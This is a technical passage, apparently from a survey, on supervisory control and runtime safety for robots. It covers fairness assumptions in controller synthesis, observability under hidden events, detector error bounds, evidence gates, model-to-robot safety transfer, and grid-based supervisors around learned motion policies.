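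A designer can make the assumption more plausible by changing something between attempts, such as the camera's viewpoint or the direction of approach. Counting failures removes the need for the assumption. After three failed grasps, for instance, the supervisor prevents a fourth and permits a new skill, "call a person", which leads to a marked state. Every run then ends after at most three grasps, if the planner keeps going and the person comes. The counter makes the plant larger, because the states before a successful grasp must now record the number of failures.

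The counter has to keep its value while the robot does other things. Conner and colleagues built a checking tool with an optional limit on consecutive failures, but the count resets whenever a different skill runs, so a robot that logs each failure before trying again never reaches the limit. The glass robot would have the same problem, because it puts the glass back between two loose grasps.

### Strategies that win by giving up

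Even where fairness is plausible, it is easy to specify incorrectly. Conner and colleagues showed this in September 2026 with supervisors that choose the next skill themselves and then receive "completed" or "failure". They generated each supervisor from a specification that combines assumptions about the skills with obligations the supervisor must meet. A specification is realizable if some supervisor can meet the obligations whenever the assumptions hold.

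They used four domains: a coffee maker, a puzzle about ferrying animals across two rivers, a simulated robot that brings groceries to a dining table, and a quadcopter that flies through gates. The coffee maker and the grocery robot each came in two versions, which makes six comparisons. No skill can fail in the basic coffee maker, so only the other five test the effect of retries.

Conner and colleagues compared two ways of handling failures. The "Fair-Outcome" formulation assumes that a skill eventually completes if the robot keeps trying. The "System-Goal" formulation assumes nothing about the skills and only requires the supervisor to reach the goal if the number of failures is finite.

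The plain version of the Fair-Outcome assumption requires that, infinitely often, the skill either is not running or completes at the next step. This is too weak for a robot that logs its failures. The skill is not running while the robot writes the log, so the assumption holds even if every attempt fails. The specification was therefore unrealizable in the river puzzle and both grocery tasks.

The natural fix is to add a flag that is set when the robot first tries a skill and cleared when the skill completes. The assumption becomes that, infinitely often, the flag is clear or the skill completes. This made all the specifications realizable, but it also created a loophole. A skill can complete only if the supervisor starts it. If an attempt fails and the supervisor never tries again, the flag stays set forever, which makes the assumption false and frees the supervisor from having to reach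 the goal.

In all 44 trials of the simpler grocery task, the synthesis tool produced a strategy with a cycle from which the goal was unreachable. In one such cycle, the robot repeated "place item" indefinitely and never moved to another location again. Conner and colleagues tried adding an explicit obligation to retry, but it changed nothing in the strategies they tested, because the false assumption cancelled that obligation too. They found the same kind of cycle in the grocery task with doors and in the quadcopter model, but not in the coffee maker or the river puzzle.

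Their checking tool finds these traps by searching the finished strategy for cycles with no path to the goal. This essentially checks the nonblocking condition, with the goal as the marked state. A supervisor computed by Ramadge and Wonham's method could not contain such a trap, because nonblocking requires a path to a marked state from every reachable state and includes no assumption that the supervisor could falsify. In this respect nonblocking, the older condition, is stronger, although it still allows a robot never to take that path.

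Conner and colleagues tried two encodings, and only System-Goal without the flag gave executable controllers in all six comparisons under both. The encoding greatly affected computing time. In single runs of the grocery task with doors, one encoding took about four minutes to establish realizability and the other took more than seven hours.

They also flew a real quadcopter more than a dozen times with System-Goal controllers. When the external tracking system briefly lost the drone, the flight skill reported a failure, and the supervisor landed the drone and disarmed it. These flights are encouraging but informal evidence, since nobody systematically recorded how many of each kind succeeded. The quadcopter's goal included a state called "failed", so passing the nonblocking check means that the controller can always reach a programmed end, which may be an aborted mission.

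### Dead ends for one particular policy

All these checks assume that the robot can follow any path in the model. Suppose the robot puts a glass back behind a bottle. The plant returns to T, which has a path to D, and a person operating the arm by remote control could reach around the bottle. But a grasp policy trained only on uncluttered tables may never be able to pick up the glass.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of situation a safe dead end in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. They study vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural policies that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, without changing the policy's weights. An action leads to a safe dead end if it passes a check of its immediate safety but leaves this policy no chance of finishing the task safely, though another controller might still succeed.

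In the simplest form of their theory, π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and Z(a) is the probability that the same policy then finishes the task safely. The best action maximizes

log π(a) + log Z(a).

A dead end has Z(a) = 0 and a score of minus infinity. Nonblocking requires only that a route to completion exists, whereas Z(a) also reflects how likely the policy is to follow it.

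Computing Z(a) would require simulating many possible futures at every step, so Nguyen and colleagues' method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. It normally executes the policy's own choice and intervenes mainly when that choice repeats an action that recently failed or led to a collision. When it intervenes, it ranks about a dozen alternatives by the policy's own preference, the predicted safety of the next movement, and a score based on recent events. Nguyen and colleagues compared VICS-G with the unmodified policy and with a method based only on the safety of the next movement. They used three simulated household tasks, each with one policy trained mainly for success and another also trained for safety.

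| Task and training | Success: policy alone / next movement only / VICS-G | Mean safety cost, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, success | 89.4% / 77.5% / 89.4% | 1.66 / 0.93 / 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety | 92.5% / 85.0% / 93.1% | 0.40 / 0.26 / 0.34 |
| Find object, success | 78.0% / 67.5% / 75.5% | 7.97 / 0.93 / 3.39 |
| Find object, safety | 85.0% / 81.5% / 85.0% | 1.12 / 0.26 / 0.86 |
| Fetch, success | 48.8% / 30.8% / 51.2% | 15.05 / 2.97 / 10.78 |
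| Fetch, safety | 57.0% / 36.6% / 55.8% | 3.47 / 1.74 / 3.01 |

Looking only at the next movement gave the lowest safety cost in every setting, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points and the episodes were shorter. This result resembles that of the glass supervisor built for safety alone, which breaks nothing but often fails to deliver. VICS-G lowered the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept success within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy's.

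It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from judging the future. Nguyen and colleagues ran VICS-G with and without the score that stands in for Z(a), leaving everything else unchanged. With the score, safety violations fell in five of the six settings and the mean cost fell in four. For the success-trained policy on the object-finding task, the cost rose and success dropped by three points. In a separate test on the fetch task with disturbed movements, a simpler method that switched to a different action after each failure lowered the cost by only 1.3%, compared with 15.9% for VICS-G with feedback on the result of its last movement.

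All of these experiments ran in simulation, and VICS-G used safety costs supplied by the simulator. Its score is a heuristic and cannot certify that a safe route remains. If VICS-G accepts the policy's choice, it never compares the alternatives, even when that choice leads to a dead end.

A designer who knows about a dead end can instead put it into the symbolic model. For the glass behind the bottle, "returned" splits into two uncontrollable endings, one with the glass in the open and one with it out of the policy's reach. The second leads to a state with no route to D, so the algorithm removes that state and then B. L becomes a dead end again, so the algorithm removes it too, followed by G and T. No safe nonblocking supervisor exists until the robot gets another skill, such as asking somebody to move the bottle.

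## Observability: deciding from what the sensors report

The supervisors described so far receive a correct report of every event, including whether a grasp ended firm or loose. But a firm grasp and a loose one may look the same in a camera image of the closed gripper. *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) and *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations* (Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues, 1988) established what a supervisor can still enforce when it misses some events. The second paper's examples come from communication protocols.

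### Histories that look the same

Divide the events into observable and hidden ones. For a history s, let obs(s) be the string that remains after deleting every hidden event, an operation known as a projection. The supervisor now decides from obs(s) alone, so it must permit the same events after any two histories with the same projection. A requirement K is observable if this restriction never forces a mistake. Formally, for all histories s and s′ in K̄ with obs(s) = obs(s′), and every controllable event e:

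if se ∈ K̄ and s′e ∈ 𝓛(P), then s′e ∈ K̄.

If e is acceptable after one history and possible after the other, it must be acceptable after both. Uncontrollable events need no such check, because controllability already covers them. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) restates the existence theorem that a nonblocking supervisor can achieve exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable.

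Suppose the glass robot's only sensor for the grasp is a camera that reports "closed" whenever the fingers have stopped around the glass. In the model, "firm" and "loose" become hidden events, and a visible, uncontrollable event "closed" follows each of them. "Miss" stays visible. Let K contain every run that ends in a delivery and never includes a loose carry, which is what the supervisor enforced when it could observe everything. Now compare two histories:

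- s = start grasp, firm, closed
- s′ = start grasp, loose, closed

Both s and s′ project to "start grasp, closed". Both are in K̄, because after s′ the robot can put the glass back and try again. But "start carry" is acceptable after s and unacceptable after s′, so K is not observable.

Carrying the glass after a "closed" report would risk a drop, so the supervisor must always forbid it, and the robot can never deliver. The plant allows "put back" only for a loosely held glass, so the robot is stuck after a firm grasp. Allowing "put back" for firmly held glasses too would only return the glass to the table, where the next successful grasp would produce the same report. No safe nonblocking supervisor exists, even though the robot's skills are as good as before. A longer memory would not help, because earlier attempts give no information about the current grip.

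To find out whether its grip is firm or loose, the robot needs another skill, "tug", in which the arm raises the glass a few millimetres and pulls at it gently. The robot can start a tug with either grip, and tugging doesn't change the grip. The skill has two visible endings: "holds", which occurs only with a firm grip, and "slips", which occurs only with a loose one. The supervisor keeps a list of the states the plant may be in, given the reports so far, and permits a carry only if it is safe from every state on the list.

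| Reports since the grasp started | Possible states | "Start carry" | Other skills permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | H or L | refused | tug, put back |
| closed, start tug, holds | H | permitted | tug |
| closed, start tug, slips | L | refused | tug, put back |

The task can finish again, because the supervisor permits the carry after the tug if the grasp is firm. This works only if tugging a loosely held glass is harmless. If the tug could break the glass, the supervisor would have to refuse the tug after "closed" for the same reason it refuses the carry.

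### Losing the single best supervisor

The argument for a single most permissive supervisor can fail when some events are hidden. For example, suppose there is a hot plate beside the table. The supervisor can lock the plate's switch but receives no signal when somebody turns the plate on, so the event "plate on" is controllable but hidden. The robot can also set a glass on the plate, and the glass will crack if the plate is on.

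One safe supervisor locks the switch and lets the robot use the plate. Another leaves the switch free and keeps the robot away from the plate. A supervisor that permitted both would let somebody turn the plate on and then let the robot put a glass on it. Both requirements are observable, but their union is not. Cai and colleagues explain that the observability test compares only histories inside the requirement. The first requirement contains no history in which the plate is on, so the test for it includes none.

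Normality restores a unique best solution by demanding more. K is normal if every plant history that looks the same as some history in K̄ is also in K̄:

K̄ = {s ∈ 𝓛(P) : obs(s) = obs(t) for some t ∈ K̄}.

Unions of normal requirements are normal, so a largest one exists. However, a supervisor enforcing a normal requirement can never disable a hidden event, because the histories with and without that event look the same. At the hot plate, normality rules out locking the switch, so the best normal solution keeps the robot away. Relative observability, introduced by Cai and colleagues, is weaker than normality but stronger than observability. It is also preserved under unions, because it compares histories in a fixed, larger set. Unlike normality, it allows a supervisor to disable hidden events, and it generally permits more behavior.

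A robot whose only controllable events are skill starts does not face this choice. Its own software starts the skills, so the supervisor can observe every start. Komenda and Masopust (2023) note in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* that normality and observability coincide when all controllable events are observable. The glass robot with its tug test therefore still has a single most permissive supervisor. It might no longer have one if a designer added a controllable event outside the robot's software, such as the switch on the hot plate.

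### The cost of hidden events

Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that checking whether a requirement is observable takes polynomial time, but the supervisor can be far larger than the plant. In his example, a hidden first event selects one of n positions and a value, 0 or 1. The plant then produces n visible binary digits, with the selected value at the selected position, and afterwards reveals the position. Which of two final events the supervisor must block depends on the digit at that position, so it has to distinguish all 2ⁿ strings of digits. For n = 30, the plant has about 2,000 states and the supervisor has more than a billion.

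That number is less of a problem for a running robot, which needs only 30 bits of memory to record which of a billion states is current. Software can often update the list of possible plant states as reports arrive instead of storing a table of every list that could occur.

Finding out whether a suitable supervisor exists is harder. Tsitsiklis proved that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether any supervisor can keep a partially observed plant free of deadlock. The survey *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) reports that there are methods for computing safe, nonblocking supervisors that no other solution strictly improves on. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) presents its own synthesis algorithm but concludes that exponential running time seems unavoidable.

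Engineers can save work by designing the supervisor on a smaller plant that leaves out some events. The result carries over to the full plant only if the smaller one is compatible with what the sensors can distinguish. In *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, Miao, Komenda and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can check the two standard compatibility conditions for every plant. Checking becomes possible, though still PSPACE-complete, if every cycle in the plant contains an observable event that the smaller plant keeps. Skill starts usually satisfy this requirement, because a robot cannot retry anything without starting a skill. But a bystander stepping in and out of a doorway creates a cycle with no skill start, so the smaller plant would also have to keep the bystander's entry or exit, and a sensor would have to report it.

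### Reports that are wrong

A learned detector can also report an event that did not happen. Suppose a neural network interprets the tug and sometimes reports "holds" for a loosely held glass. The modeller can represent this by letting "holds" occur with either grip. After that report the plant may be in H or L, so the supervisor has to refuse the carry, and the robot is no better off than with the camera alone. As with drops, one false report in a million is enough to remove the whole benefit of the tug.

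To model a missed report, the modeller can add an unobservable copy of the event that leads to the same state. *Supervisory Control of Networked Discrete Event Systems with Timing Structure* (Alves, 2017) studies supervisors that receive reports over a network that can delay or lose them. Miao and colleagues mention an extension to sensors under attack.

Whether a missed report or a false one is more dangerous depends on how the supervisor uses the report. The glass supervisor permits a carry only after "holds", so a missed report may mean another tug, while a false report may lead to a broken glass. The doorway supervisor forces a stop after "steps in", so a false report causes a needless stop and a missed one causes a collision. Where designers have the choice, it is safer to make permission depend on receiving a report, because the robot then stays still if the sensor stops reporting.

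### A limit on every detector

If a detector sometimes errs, a designer who wants any deliveries has to accept some risk. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on the bargain. Their Theorem 2 concerns two states that call for different decisions, such as a firm and a loose grip, and any fixed procedure that collects observations and then permits a set of actions. It relates three quantities:

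- r, the risk, is the probability that the procedure permits an unsafe action when the grip is loose.
- w, the wrongful refusal rate, is the probability that it refuses the carry when the grip is firm.
- d, the total variation distance, measures how well the observations distinguish the two states. For any set of possible observations, each state gives a probability of landing in that set, and d is the largest difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if both states produce the same observations equally often and 1 if some test separates them perfectly.

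The theorem states that

r + w + d ≥ 1.

The proof starts with a loose grip, for which the procedure permits the carry with probability at most r. The procedure's decision depends only on the observations and perhaps some internal randomness, so changing the grip from loose to firm can raise that probability by at most d. The procedure therefore permits a firm carry with probability at most r + d. That probability is 1 − w, so 1 − w ≤ r + d.

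Suppose the distance d is 0.8 and the designer accepts a risk of 1%. Then w is at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.8 = 0.19, so the robot must refuse at least 19% of its firm grasps. Cutting refusals to 5% at the same risk would require a distance of at least 0.94. No decision rule can beat this bound. But if the procedure receives only the detector's reports, d is measured on those reports, and retraining the detector can raise d up to the limit set by the raw images.

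The share of firm grasps refused may be well above 19%. For example, if the detector outputs a score with normally distributed noise of the same size for both grips, and the distance is again 0.8, the best threshold with a 1% risk refuses about 41% of firm grasps.

With the camera that reports only "closed", d is 0, so a supervisor that accepts no risk has to refuse every carry. Wan and colleagues describe this case as the statistical form of the 1988 observability condition and do not claim to be the first to identify it. They add a measure of what is lost when sensors only partly distinguish the states.

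They also list ways to operate safely without resolving the ambiguity. A designer can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by using a gripper that locks mechanically. The robot can take only actions that are safe in both states, as it does when it tugs after a "closed" reading. Or it can hand control to a separately certified fallback.

### Looking again

A sensing action such as the tug helps by raising d. The theorem also covers procedures that choose each test based on earlier results, in which case d measures how well the best sequence of tests could distinguish the two states. Repeating tests doesn't help if none of them can tell the states apart. If firm and loose grips look identical in every picture of a closed gripper, a thousand pictures give no more information than one. For one standard model, with linear measurements and independent normal noise, Wan and colleagues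 derive an upper limit on d that grows with the square root of the number of looks, so the limit for four looks is at most twice the limit for one.

Suppose a tug reports "holds" for 90% of firm grips and 10% of loose ones, which gives a distance of 0.8. If errors on repeated tugs are independent, the designer can choose among rules like these:

| Rule for permitting the carry | Loose grips permitted | Firm grips refused |
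|---|---|---|
| one tug, "holds" | 10% | 10% |
| two tugs, both "holds" | 1% | 19% |
| four tugs, at least three "holds" | 0.4% | 5% |

The second rule meets the bound exactly, because two such tugs still have a distance of 0.8. Four have a higher one.

Independence is a strong assumption for a learned detector, or for any test repeated on the same glass. Suppose 5% of loosely held glasses stick to the fingers through every tug. Then no rule based on counting tugs can bring the risk below 5% unless it also refuses glasses that passed every tug. If each repetition gave the same answer as the first, all three rules would have the error rates of a single tug. A second test that fails for different reasons, such as a touch sensor in the fingertip, would be more useful than another tug. Risk can also build up when a planner keeps proposing actions until one passes, as Wan and colleagues show.

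### Demanding evidence before a step

A robot's software can require evidence before permitting an action. *PIER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that determines before each stage of a manipulation task whether the robot may proceed, should observe again or must stop. The calling program submits a record with a visual confidence, a contact confidence, a slip score, an overload flag and identifiers for the underlying sensor data. With the default settings, the interface returns "proceed" if the visual confidence is at least 0.70, the contact confidence is at least 0.65 and the slip score is at most 0.35. A missing touch reading counts as a failure. After the first failure in a stage, the interface requests one new observation, and after a second failure it stops the task. An overload always leads to a stop.

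Li and colleagues tested the gate on synthetic readings. Each condition had 120 cases in which the robot should proceed and 120 in which it should not, because contact was absent or the object was slipping.

| Condition | Wrongly allowed: one look / second look permitted | Wrongly refused: one look / second look permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | 5 / 7 | 57 / 18 |
| Missing touch readings | 0 / 0 | 42 / 18 |
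| Reassuring scores, half a second old | 120 / 120 | 0 / 0 |
| Fresh but falsely reassuring scores | 120 / 120 | 0 / 0 |

With noisy scores, the second look removed two-thirds of the wrongful refusals but let two more bad cases through. The risk rose because this gate needs only one good reading out of two, whereas the second tug rule requires both. The noise in the two readings was independent, which favours a second look.

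In the last two conditions, good and bad cases produced identical scores, so d was 0 and no threshold could have helped. Li and colleagues also tried rejecting any reading older than 100 milliseconds. With the old readings, 120 cases were wrongly allowed and none wrongly refused before this limit was added, and the limit swapped those two counts. The sum r + w stayed at 1, as the theorem requires when d is 0. The age limit had no effect on false scores from recent readings.

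Li and colleagues claim no advance in decision logic, because an ordinary Boolean rule reproduced all of the gate's single-look decisions. They ran their tests in software without moving a robot, and they claim neither calibrated touch sensing nor certified physical safety. A check of 1,600 input combinations found no violation of the gate's declared rules, but they do not regard this as a general safety proof. The gate also depends on its caller to supply recent, synchronised readings and to count retries accurately, since renaming a stage resets its count.

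The gate's "proceed" would be another report to the supervisor that can be false. The stored record shows which readings led to each decision. This should help an engineer trace a broken glass to a bad reading, but Li and colleagues have not measured whether it speeds up diagnosis.

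## From the symbolic model to the physical robot

A false "holds" report leaves the model in H while the glass hangs loosely between the fingers. The supervisor then permits the carry, which is correct according to the model, but the glass may fall. All the theorems so far concern strings of events in an automaton. To apply them to a robot, an engineer has to show that the model's state correctly describes the physical state for as long as the robot runs.

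### The transfer argument

Let x be a complete physical state, with the positions and speeds of the robot, the glass and everybody nearby. Write x ~ q if the model state q describes x correctly. For example, x ~ H if no skill is running and the fingers grip the glass firmly enough to carry it. Divide the run into short steps of, say, one millisecond. In most steps no event occurs, so the model stays in the same state while the robot moves. Safety transfers from the model to the robot under four conditions:

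- Matching start: x₀ ~ q₀, where x₀ is the physical state when the software starts.
- Matching steps: suppose x ~ q and the next step leads to x′. If no event occurs, x′ ~ q. If the software records an event e that is possible in q, x′ ~ δ(q, e).
- Safe meaning: if x ~ q and q is not forbidden, then x is physically safe.
- No bypass: no skill starts without the supervisor's permission, and the software records every skill ending and every outside event as an uncontrollable event that is possible in the current model state.

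Suppose the supervisor keeps the automaton out of its forbidden states. The proof shows by induction that after every step, the model state describes the physical state and is one that the supervised automaton can reach. This holds at the beginning because of the matching start. Suppose it holds after k steps. If the next event is a skill start, the supervisor has permitted it, and if it is an uncontrollable event, the supervisor always permits it. The supervised automaton can therefore make the same move, and the new model state describes the new physical state because of matching steps. If no event occurs, the model state stays the same and still describes the physical state. The claim therefore holds after k + 1 steps. Because the model never enters a forbidden state, every physical state is safe.

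*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the same conditions and proof to software that checks the tool calls of language-model agents.

The argument covers only safety. It allows the model to contain events that never happen on the robot. These events don't invalidate a proof that no glass can fall, but they can create a path to D that exists only in the model. For example, if "delivered" can follow "start carry" in the automaton but the person's door is always locked, the automaton is nonblocking even though the robot never delivers. Moor, Baier and Wittmann (2013), in *Consistent Abstractions for the Purpose of Supervisory Control*, study the extra conditions an abstraction must meet for nonblocking to carry over to the actual plant.

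### How each condition can fail

Suppose somebody restarts the robot's software while the gripper is holding a glass. The model starts in state T, so the supervisor permits "start grasp". The skill begins by opening the fingers, and the glass falls. The model's initial state did not match the robot's actual state, and checking the gripper at startup would have prevented the accident.

The model can stop matching the robot even when no event occurs. If condensation makes the glass slippery halfway through a carry, the model stays in CH although CL now describes the robot better. The designer can fix this by letting CH also cover slippery glasses, but then "dropped" must be possible in CH, and the supervisor has to refuse every carry. A model state that covers more physical situations is generally easier to keep correct, but it lets the supervisor permit fewer actions.

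Safe meaning fails if the designer forbids only X, the fallen glass, and the gripper squeezes a thin glass until it cracks. The model is then in H, a permitted state, even though the glass is broken.

A program can bypass the supervisor by sending commands straight to the motors, as an engineer's test script might. Access rights prevent this if only the supervised program can reach the motors. They don't help if the bystander at the doorway steps in where no camera can see them, because the software records no "steps in" event and the supervisor never forces the stop. Gu and Zhu recommend halting whenever a reported event is impossible in the current model state, such as "delivered" during a grasp. This catches some errors, but it misses events that are never reported and events that are reported late but are still possible in the current state.

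The designer can ensure while writing the model that the robot and the model start in matching states, and that the states the model labels safe are physically safe. For a robot with neural policies, it is less certain that each step the robot takes will match a step in the model, because that depends on the policies' behavior and the detectors' outputs.

### What happens while a skill runs

During a ten-second carry, the model stays in CH while the robot passes through thousands of physical states. Safe meaning requires all of these states to be safe. A supervisor that acts only at the boundaries between skills can't help ensure this, because it makes one decision before the carry begins and the next after it ends. The arm could swing the glass into a door frame during the carry even if all the supervisor's decisions were correct.

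Each skill therefore needs its own safety property, which someone has to establish separately. For the carry, the property might be that if the skill starts from a state that H describes and bumps in the floor stay below a stated size, then the glass stays upright and clear of obstacles until the skill ends, and the skill ends in one of the listed ways. Engineers call such a statement a contract because it pairs an assumption with a guarantee.

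*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) gives separate contracts for the high and low levels of a controller. The high-level contract limits the distance between consecutive reference points. The low-level contract specifies a settling time, after which the system stays within a given tolerance of the reference point. If the tolerance is 2 cm, a planner can keep its reference points 2 cm further from every obstacle. The tolerance doesn't apply until the settling time has passed, so the planner also needs a limit on how far the arm can stray on the way. The tolerance and this limit both depend on the design of the low-level controller and the maximum size of the disturbances. A control engineer can often derive them for a conventional tracking controller. A neural policy usually comes with a success rate instead, which gives no limit on how far the arm may stray.

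Monitoring the robot during a skill narrows the gap between the symbolic model and the physical robot but does not close it. Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, supervise a 6,000 kg mobile robot every 50 milliseconds. They distinguish the states the robot may be in at the end of an interval from those it may pass through during the interval. At 1 metre per second, a robot travels 5 cm between checks, far enough to clip the corner of a table even if it is clear of the table at both checks. Their conditions cover the whole interval for the recovery controller but only the end of the interval for the learned policy. They completed 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground but do not claim that these verify the theorem's conditions. Applying the guarantee to the physical robot would also require justified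 bounds on the model's errors and a way to account for errors in the estimated state.

### Supervisors in layers

A designer can also divide the carry into smaller pieces, such as lifting, turning and handing over, and give them their own supervisor. Zhong and Wonham introduced the classical theory of layered supervisors in 1990. In their scheme, which Ngo and Seow (2018) describe in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Real-Time Supervisory Control*, a high-level supervisor commands a low-level one that controls the actual system, and a reporting channel passes selected information back up. The layers are hierarchically consistent if the low-level supervisor can fully carry out any task that is controllable in the high-level model.

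The nine-state glass plant could be the high-level model. A more detailed plant would add the events "start slow turn", "start fast turn" and "enter side room", and deleting these three events from every string would give back the high-level model. Such a deletion can hide a dead end. Suppose the robot can enter a side room during the carry and then cannot get out. The high-level model is still in CH, where "delivered" appears possible. The observer property rules out such hidden dead ends by requiring that, whenever the high-level model has a way to finish, every detailed history that fits the events so far can be continued to finish in that way.

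Deleting events from the model can also hide a means of control. Suppose a firmly held glass falls only after a fast turn, which the low-level supervisor can block. The small model leaves out the turn, so "dropped" can directly follow "start carry", and the high-level supervisor has to block all carries. Local control consistency excludes this case. It requires that if an uncontrollable high-level event can occur after some sequence of deleted events, it can also occur after a sequence whose deleted events are all uncontrollable. Here the glass can drop only after "start fast turn", which is controllable, so the condition fails. The designer can repair the model by keeping "start fast turn" in it. The high-level supervisor then allows the carry and blocks the fast turn.

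Komenda and Masopust (2022), in *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, explain that these two conditions were designed for supervisors that observe every event. When some events are hidden, two histories that look the same in the small model must also correspond to detailed histories that look the same. They prove that checking this condition is PSPACE-hard even for finite automata, so they also give two simpler rules. The condition holds if the small model keeps every observable event, or if it keeps only observable events.

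Timing needs similar care. Ngo and Seow add a clock tick to the events and let the high-level model merge several ticks into one, as long as time still cannot stop in that model. Without this condition, designers would often have to go back to the detailed model to check a deadline.

### From grid cells to motion

Both layers in this theory are automata, and a moving arm is not. To connect them, engineers divide the space of physical states into a finite grid and compute which cells the robot may reach from each cell under each command. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, define what such a grid model must satisfy. Let f(x, u) be the set of states in which the robot may be after it has applied command u from state x for a fixed time. Let F(c, u) be the set of cells that the model lists as possible after u in cell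 c. A feedback refinement relation between robot and grid requires, for every state x in every cell c and every command u that the model allows in c:

- the robot can execute u from x;
- F(c, u) contains every cell that contains a state in f(x, u).

This is the matching-steps condition for motion. The grid model must list every cell the robot can reach, though it may also list cells the robot never reaches. Reissig and colleagues prove that if the model meets this condition, any controller that works on it also works on the robot. The running program only has to find the robot's current cell and apply a command the controller allows there. Under earlier relations, the program could need the exact physical state, and could also have to contain the entire grid model, which may have billions of transitions. Reissig and colleagues also prove that their relation is necessary if every controller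 for the grid is to carry over in this simple way.

To compute F(c, u), a program simulates the motion from the centre of the cell and draws a box around the end point that is large enough for every other starting point and every disturbance. If h contains the cell's half-widths and b the largest disturbances, the half-widths of the box after time τ are

h′ = e^(Lτ) h + ∫₀^τ e^(Ls) b ds.

The matrix L bounds how fast neighbouring motions drift apart under the command. Every cell that the box touches goes into F(c, u).

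Suppose a cart carries the glass along a rail divided into 10 cm cells. The command is 0.4 metres per second for half a second, and the speed may be off by up to 0.08 metres per second. Neighbouring motions don't drift apart here, so L is 0 and h′ = h + bτ = 5 + 4 = 9 cm. From the cell between 0 and 10 cm, the centre moves from 5 to 25 cm, so the cart ends somewhere between 16 and 34 cm. That range overlaps three cells, the last of which runs from 30 to 40 cm. If a wall stands at 36 cm, that whole cell counts as an obstacle, and the controller has to refuse the command even though the cart would always stop at least 2 cm short of the wall. With 5 cm cells, the wall lies in the cell from 35 to 40 cm, which the cart cannot reach, so the controller can permit the command. A coarse grid is therefore as safe as a fine one, but it makes the controller refuse more commands. Grid-based shields, such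 as those in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), are sound because of the same over-approximation.

A cell counts as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal, and as an obstacle if it touches one. If the position sensor may be off by 1 cm, a cart at 9.5 cm can appear in either of two cells, and the controller has to be correct for both. The relation must therefore connect each physical state to every cell that the sensor might report. Reissig and colleagues show with a small example that treating sensor error as additional motion isn't enough.

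Reissig and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to patrol between two places in a maze. The grid divided position and orientation into about 91,000 cells, with 49 possible commands in each. The program computed about 37 million transitions in 2.25 seconds and found a controller in another 0.54 seconds. When they used a less accurate model, with one worst-case drift bound for all commands instead of a separate bound for each, there were 16% more transitions and no controller existed.

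### A symbolic supervisor around learned motion

Kumar and colleagues apply this method to robot arms that have learned a movement from demonstrations. The learned component is a function that gives a velocity for every position in the workspace, so the arm can start from any of them. Nothing ensures that the resulting path avoids obstacles, stays within the motors' limits, or even ends at the goal.

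The grid model describes only the end of the arm, as a point with a position and a velocity, and leaves out the learned function. The controller compensates for the arm's weight and inertia so that the point accelerates as commanded, apart from some error. A single disturbance bound covers both this error and outside forces. The grid has to include velocity because an arm that is still clear of an obstacle may already be moving too fast to stop in time.

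Before the task starts, a program computes the winning set, which contains the cells from which the arm can reach the goal safely whatever the disturbances do within their bounds. The standard computation for such a task starts from the goal cells, V₀, and works outwards:

Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ ∪ {safe cells c : for some u, F(c, u) is nonempty and F(c, u) ⊆ Vₖ}.

The program adds a cell to the set if at least one command from that cell can lead only to cells already in the set. For each cell in the set, it stores the commands that keep the arm inside the set.

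While the arm moves, the software repeats a check five or ten times per second:

1. It measures the position and velocity and computes the acceleration that would follow the learned path.
2. It predicts the motion until the next decision and enlarges the prediction by the disturbance bound.
3. If every cell that the enlarged prediction touches is in the winning set, the arm executes this acceleration.
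4. Otherwise the software overrides it with a stored command, chosen to stay close to the learned path and to change the acceleration as little as possible.

The enlarged prediction covers the entire interval between two decisions, not only its end, so the arm cannot hit an obstacle partway through. Once the way is clear, the software steers the arm back to the learned path.

The check gives a weaker guarantee about reaching the goal than about safety. A passed check shows that the arm can still reach the goal (nonblocking), not that it will (liveness), though Kumar and colleagues treat it as a guarantee that the arm will get there. If the learned path stopped short of the goal but inside the winning set, the arm could hover there and pass every check. A designer could prevent this by setting a deadline, after which the software executes only backup commands that reduce the number of steps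 to the goal.

Kumar and colleagues ran 300 simulated trials, using ten handwriting shapes, three learning methods and ten starting points for each combination of shape and method. Most included obstacles, pushes or both. They compared their supervisor with an existing safety filter, which adjusts each velocity command slightly to satisfy constraints.

| Result | Symbolic supervisor | Safety filter |
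|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | 287 of 300 | 197 of 300 |
| Collided | 0 | 54 |
| Exceeded the acceleration limit | 0 | 130 |
| Returned to the path after a deviation | 93% | 53% |
| Average error from the learned path | 7.5 mm | 19.0 mm |
| Variation in acceleration | 0.249 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² |

The absence of collisions matches the theory's prediction. The size of the advantage over the filter is less certain, because Kumar and colleagues used the filter's published settings without tuning them for these tasks. The filter also gives no acceleration commands, so they inferred its accelerations from changes in velocity. The symbolic supervisor moved the arm less smoothly, probably because it chooses from a finite list of accelerations.

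Of the 13 failures, 12 occurred with paths learned by a neural network, one with a mixture of linear models and none with polynomials. The learning method affected completion but not the safety results. Timeouts and joint-limit violations caused most of the failures, and a hovering arm would cause a timeout.

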